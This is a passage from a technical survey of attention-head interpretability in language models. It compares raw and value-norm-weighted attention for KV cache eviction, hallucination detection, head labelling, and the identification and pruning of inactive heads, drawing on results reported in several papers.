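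Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, follow attention through several steps to estimate which tokens the model will use later, then multiply that estimate by the value norm. They justify the multiplication by noting that a token's contribution has length α_j ‖f_j‖. That length measures the effect of zeroing the token's value, but their method deletes the token. They avoid the most harmful consequence of this difference by giving sinks an infinite score, so the method never drops them.

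The deletion formula, α_j ‖w − f_j‖, would protect many sinks without a special rule. A sink with a large weight and a vector near zero gets a high score if w, the average of the other vectors, is long. In the three-token example, the formula scores the first token far above the others. But it gives only the effect on one head's output at one position. A compression method also has to predict which tokens later positions will attend to, and errors in that prediction may matter more than how the method accounts for the value vector.

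### Detecting hallucinated spans

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, compared raw and norm-weighted attention for detecting hallucinations, a task that doesn't involve removing tokens. Their detector marks the parts of an answer that contradict or go beyond the source text. For each token in the answer, it takes from every head the average attention the token receives and two measures of how widely attention is spread. A trained classifier then predicts whether the token belongs to a hallucinated span.

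The attention comes from Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B reading answers that other models wrote. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of marked tokens that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector marks.

| Task | Llama, raw | Llama, norm-weighted | Qwen, raw | Qwen, norm-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 56.3 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 55.3 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 55.4 |
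| News summaries | 42.7 | 44.5 | 41.5 | 39.9 |

Norm weighting improved the summary results with Llama but made them worse with Qwen, and neither version was consistently better. The largest difference appeared when Ogasa and Arase used only the average attention each token receives. For question answering with Llama, they report 54.6 for raw attention and 45.9 for norm-weighted attention. The 54.6 is probably a mistake, since the precision and recall they list imply 50.4, which is still higher than 45.9.

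Norms may not help much here because the detector uses only attention among the answer's tokens. It leaves out the first token of the prompt, where attention and contribution usually differ most. The classifier can also learn to give less weight to heads whose raw attention is misleading, so correcting the attention in advance may add little.

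## Finding heads that contribute little

Researchers often name attention heads after the tokens they attend to. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, and a duplicate-token head attends to an earlier copy of the current token. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. A head may fit one of these descriptions and still add almost nothing to the residual stream on most inputs.

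### Labels based on attention patterns

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module* assigns such labels by comparing a head's attention with a grid D, which has a 1 for each pair of positions that fits the pattern and a 0 elsewhere. Its default score is the share of the head's attention that falls on the marked pairs:

Σ_ij D_ij α_ij / Σ_ij α_ij

To find induction heads, researchers usually run the model on random tokens that repeat. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of N = 1,000 common tokens followed by a second copy of it. The induction score is then

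I = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_i α_{i, i−N+1}, for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

that is, the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

Every position in this sum has an earlier match, but matches may be rare in ordinary text. Without one, induction heads often attend to the first token, whose value vector is usually short. A head can therefore have an induction score near 1 and still write very little at most positions in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues calculate the score on ordinary text, but they also average only over pairs of tokens that fit the pattern.

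The same name can also refer to different measurements. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the "induction score" is the attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is the duplicate-token pattern. A textbook induction head would score low because it attends to the token after that copy.

A head that attends to the right token may still not matter much. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examined heads in EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct that attend strongly to the context needed to translate an ambiguous phrase. Lowering this attention did not significantly reduce accuracy. The paper suggests that other heads do the same job, though short value vectors could also explain this.

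*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a score based only on attention can't distinguish two heads with the same attention pattern but different output matrices. One head could write ten times as much as the other.

### Recomputing a label with norms

Replacing each attention weight with its norm-weighted version gives

Σ_ij D_ij α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖ / Σ_ij α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

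This pools the positions, so positions where the head's terms are long count for more. The alternative is to rescale the scores at each position to sum to 1, then average over positions. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) rescales this way, using value-vector norms. It scores heads in models such as Llama-2-7B by how much they attend to the next token of a repeated sequence, or to the last token of a multi-token name.

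Pooling and averaging give the same answer with raw attention, because every position has a total weight of 1, but they can differ a lot with norms. Suppose five of a text's 100 positions have an earlier match. At those five, an induction head puts 80% of its attention on the matched token and 20% on the first token. At the other 95, it puts 90% on the first token and 10% on ordinary tokens. The first token's transformed value vector has length 0.1, and all the others have length 2.

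| Share of the head's total | Raw attention | Norms, averaged over positions | Norms, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched token, at the five positions with a match | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Matched token, at all positions | 4% | 5% | 22% |
| First token, at all positions | 87% | 30% | 24% |

The average measures how often the head works as an induction head, and the pooled version measures how much of what it writes comes from doing so. Based on raw attention over the whole text, we would classify this as a first-token head, although the first token supplies only about a quarter of the total vector length.

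These shares are normalised, so they don't show how much the head writes. A label is therefore more useful alongside the average norm of the head's output relative to other heads in the same layer.

The score also depends on whether the calculation includes the first token. TransformerLens has an option to leave it out. With that option on, a head that puts 99% of its attention on the first token and 1% on the previous token would get a perfect score as a previous-token head. With the first token included and the vector lengths above, its norm-weighted score would be 17%.

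As with individual tokens, a constant common to all the value vectors can change every share computed from norms. If moving the value bias out of the vectors changes a head's label, the label depends more on the choice of baseline than on which tokens the head uses.

Some labels also describe what a head writes. "Copying head", for example, implies that attending to a token makes the model more likely to output it, which can't be established from attention or length. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures this separately by passing a source token's embedding through the head's value and output matrices and taking the dot product of the result with the target word's column in the unembedding matrix.

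The final check is to remove the head and see whether the model's predictions change. One removal method, used in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, sets a head's attention scores to their mean. If all the scores at a position are equal, softmax spreads the attention evenly. For a head that normally attends mostly to the first token, whose value vector is short, this could lengthen the output, so it would be a poor test of whether the head is inactive. Setting the head's output to zero avoids that problem.

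### Twelve scores for inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used zeroing to compare 12 ways of finding inactive heads. They started with six scores.

| Score for a head | The head counts as inactive if the score is |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | High |
| Average entropy of its attention, which is low when a few tokens get most of the weight | Low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Low |
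| Average length of all value vectors | Low |
| Length of its output at the last position | Low |
| Average length of its output over all positions | Low |

The other six are the same scores, each divided by its average over the layer's heads. For example, with a threshold of 0.1, the layer-normalised version of the last score selects heads whose output norm is less than a tenth of the layer's average.

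They tested 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. As the model read each question, they scored the heads in each layer and zeroed the outputs of those past a threshold, so the zeroed heads could differ between questions. For each scoring method, they tried seven thresholds, chosen to select up to about 30% of the heads, and recorded the largest share they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's.

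The table compares first-token attention with the best of the other 11 scores for each model. It includes Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo 2 7B and its three fine-tuned versions, and the three models where first-token attention did better.

| Model | First-token attention (% of heads zeroed) | Best other score (% of heads zeroed) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56 | 17.11 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.42 | 8.34 |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 1.70 | 18.95 |
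| OLMo 2 7B DPO | 2.14 | 20.60 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.46 | 19.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.34 | 8.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.55 | 7.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04 | 9.88 |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61 | 12.18 |

The layer-normalised average output norm was the best score for eight of the 14 models, including the first five in the table. Where first-token attention was best, its lead was at most 1.2 percentage points.

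The 12.18% average uses the best of 11 scores for each model, while the average for first-token attention uses only that one score. Someone who had to choose one score in advance would therefore average less than 12.18%. But this can't explain the whole gap. Results for the layer-normalised output norm alone are published for nine models, and even if its result were zero for the other five, it would average 8.8%, nearly twice as much as first-token attention.

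Part of the reason is that some models don't use the first token as their main sink. OLMo 2 7B tends to use two sinks, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. In either model, a head that attends mostly to a sink other than the first token can write very little without giving the first token much attention. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold for attention on the first token to 7.7%, which is too low to suggest that a head is using that token as a sink.

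That threshold also varied between tests. Selecting the same share of heads took a threshold of 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 0.109 on WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to. The selected heads were concentrated in later layers on MMLU and in early layers on PIQA. For the layer-normalised output norm, the thresholds were between 0.435 and 0.473 and the selected heads were in similar layers on all three tests.

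The scores also select different heads within one model. When each score was set to select about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, first-token attention selected fewer than 19% of the heads selected by any score based on entropy, value vectors or outputs. Two random selections would overlap by about 10%.

On the other two tests, the best alternative again found about twice as many removable heads as first-token attention: 21.38% against 10.01% on PIQA, and 14.45% against 6.90% on WinoGrande. But the layer-normalised output norm was the best score for only five models on PIQA and seven on WinoGrande. First-token attention was erratic on PIQA, finding 31.30% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and none in its base model.

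**Norms before the output matrix.** Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure a head's output before multiplying it by W_O. They explain in an appendix that W_O maps all the heads into a shared space, where their contributions can cancel, and that they didn't want a measure of one head to include W_O's parameters. As they note, zeroing a head has the same effect under either definition, but the definition can still change which heads a threshold selects. They checked three models and, when measuring after W_O, found fewer removable heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B but more in Qwen2.5-7B. Measuring before W_O also doesn't account for cancellation, since the model still adds the heads together afterwards.

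The 12.18% is an average over inputs, so it doesn't mean that 12% of a model's heads are always useless. The percentage also depends on more than the length of the heads' output vectors. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changed the distribution of any score, yet the removable share in OLMo 2 7B rose from 8.34% to 18.95% after the first stage of fine-tuning. The later layers may have become less sensitive to these heads' outputs. The 1% cutoff could also exaggerate the change, since a small difference in accuracy can decide whether a threshold meets it.

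The method doesn't make a model faster, because the program has to compute a head's output before it can measure the output's length. All three tests are also multiple-choice, so the model only has to compare a few given answers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues didn't test longer generated answers. They say that zeroing one head by mistake in such an answer could ruin the rest of the text.

### Where first-token attention works

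Heavy attention to the first token can still be a good sign that a head is removable. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) zeroed one head at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Zeroing a head with high first-token attention consistently left MMLU accuracy close to normal, whereas zeroing one with low first-token attention had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

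They then permanently removed the heads that attend most to the first token, except in the first and last layers. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests. Mag-SP and Wanda-SP are existing pruning methods. Mag-SP uses the size of the weights, and Wanda-SP uses both weights and activations.

| Model | Pruning ratio | Original (%) | First-token attention (%) | Wanda-SP (%) | Mag-SP (%) |
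|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8 | 64.1 | 59.4 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9 | 64.3 | 61.8 | 50.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6 | 69.4 | 57.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3 | 63.1 | 57.2 | 40.3 |

This is compatible with the finding that first-token attention misses many inactive heads, because the heads it ranks highest can be safe to remove even if many others are too. Sok and colleagues didn't compare first-token attention with output norms, so their results don't show which is better for permanent pruning. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a quarter of the heads lowered MMLU accuracy from 65.3% to 52.4%, which fits Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' finding that first-token attention could safely select only about 9% of that model's heads.

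First-token attention compares less favourably on perplexity, which in the same Llama model rose from 7.71 to 20.55 with this method but only to 10.75 with Wanda-SP. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on whether the aim is to preserve the model's answers on tests or its prediction of ordinary text.

Text length may account for some of the disagreement about first-token attention. Sok and colleagues calculated it on MMLU questions without worked examples, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues included five, which made most prompts about 3,000 tokens long. Sok and colleagues found that average attention to the first token falls as texts get longer. They call this an inevitable result of softmax, but softmax only forces the average weight per token to fall, not the weight on any particular token. The decline was slowest in the heads with the strongest sinks.

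They also point out that their score may fail in models with another way to absorb spare attention, such as a constant in the softmax denominator. For example, a head in gpt-oss-120b could write nothing while giving the first token almost no attention, but its output norm would still be close to zero.

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) argues against calling such heads redundant. It agrees that removing them does little harm, but reports that reinitialising them, followed by brief training, restores useful attention and changes how the model behaves. By this account, a head with a small output has capacity that the model isn't using but that could still be useful.

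### Heads that are active only on some text

A head can also be inactive on one kind of text and important on another. Guo and colleagues found that head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B (counting both from zero) attends mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles but to other tokens in code from GitHub. When they zeroed the head's output, the model's prediction error rose substantially on code but hardly changed on Wikipedia.

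Someone who studied this head only on Wikipedia text would call it a first-token head and could reasonably conclude that the model doesn't need it. A removal test on the same narrow sample wouldn't help, because it would support the same conclusion as the attention map. Guo and colleagues chose this head because its behaviour is easy to describe, and report that many other heads also depend on context, often in less obvious ways.

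This is a risk for any method that removes a fixed set of heads. Sok and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to choose which heads to remove. Removing 12.5% of the heads in Qwen3-4B lowered MMLU accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.0%, but accuracy on the maths problems in GSM8K fell from 86.1% to 31.7%, and the share of HumanEval programming problems solved fell from 75.0% to 54.3%. Some heads that do little on multiple-choice questions may be active when the model works through a problem. But GSM8K and HumanEval also require long answers, in which small errors can accumulate, so the results don't prove that the removed heads specialise in maths or code.

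A head may also be active at only some positions within one text, as in the toy task from *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, where it has to switch off at flagged tokens. If the active positions are rare, an average output norm can hide them. For example, a head that writes a vector of length 10 at one position in 100 and vectors of length 0.1 elsewhere has an average norm of about 0.2. The largest norm, or a high percentile, would reveal the rare active positions.

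Changes in a head's output norm between texts can also suggest what the head does. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for heads whose average output norm rises as a text becomes more like a story. They found two heads with a rank correlation of at least 0.5 in GPT-2 small, three in Gemma-2-2B and 28 in Llama-3.1-8B.

They then zeroed each model's set of heads and measured whether prediction error rose more on texts that were more like stories. The correlation between story-likeness and the rise in error was about zero in GPT-2, 0.13 in Gemma and 0.27 in Llama. For neurons chosen in a similar way, it was between 0.65 and 0.84. The sets of neurons were much larger, with 4,157 in Llama, so the comparison doesn't show that heads matter less for stories. But in GPT-2, the two heads that wrote more on stories were no more important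 for predicting stories than for predicting other text.
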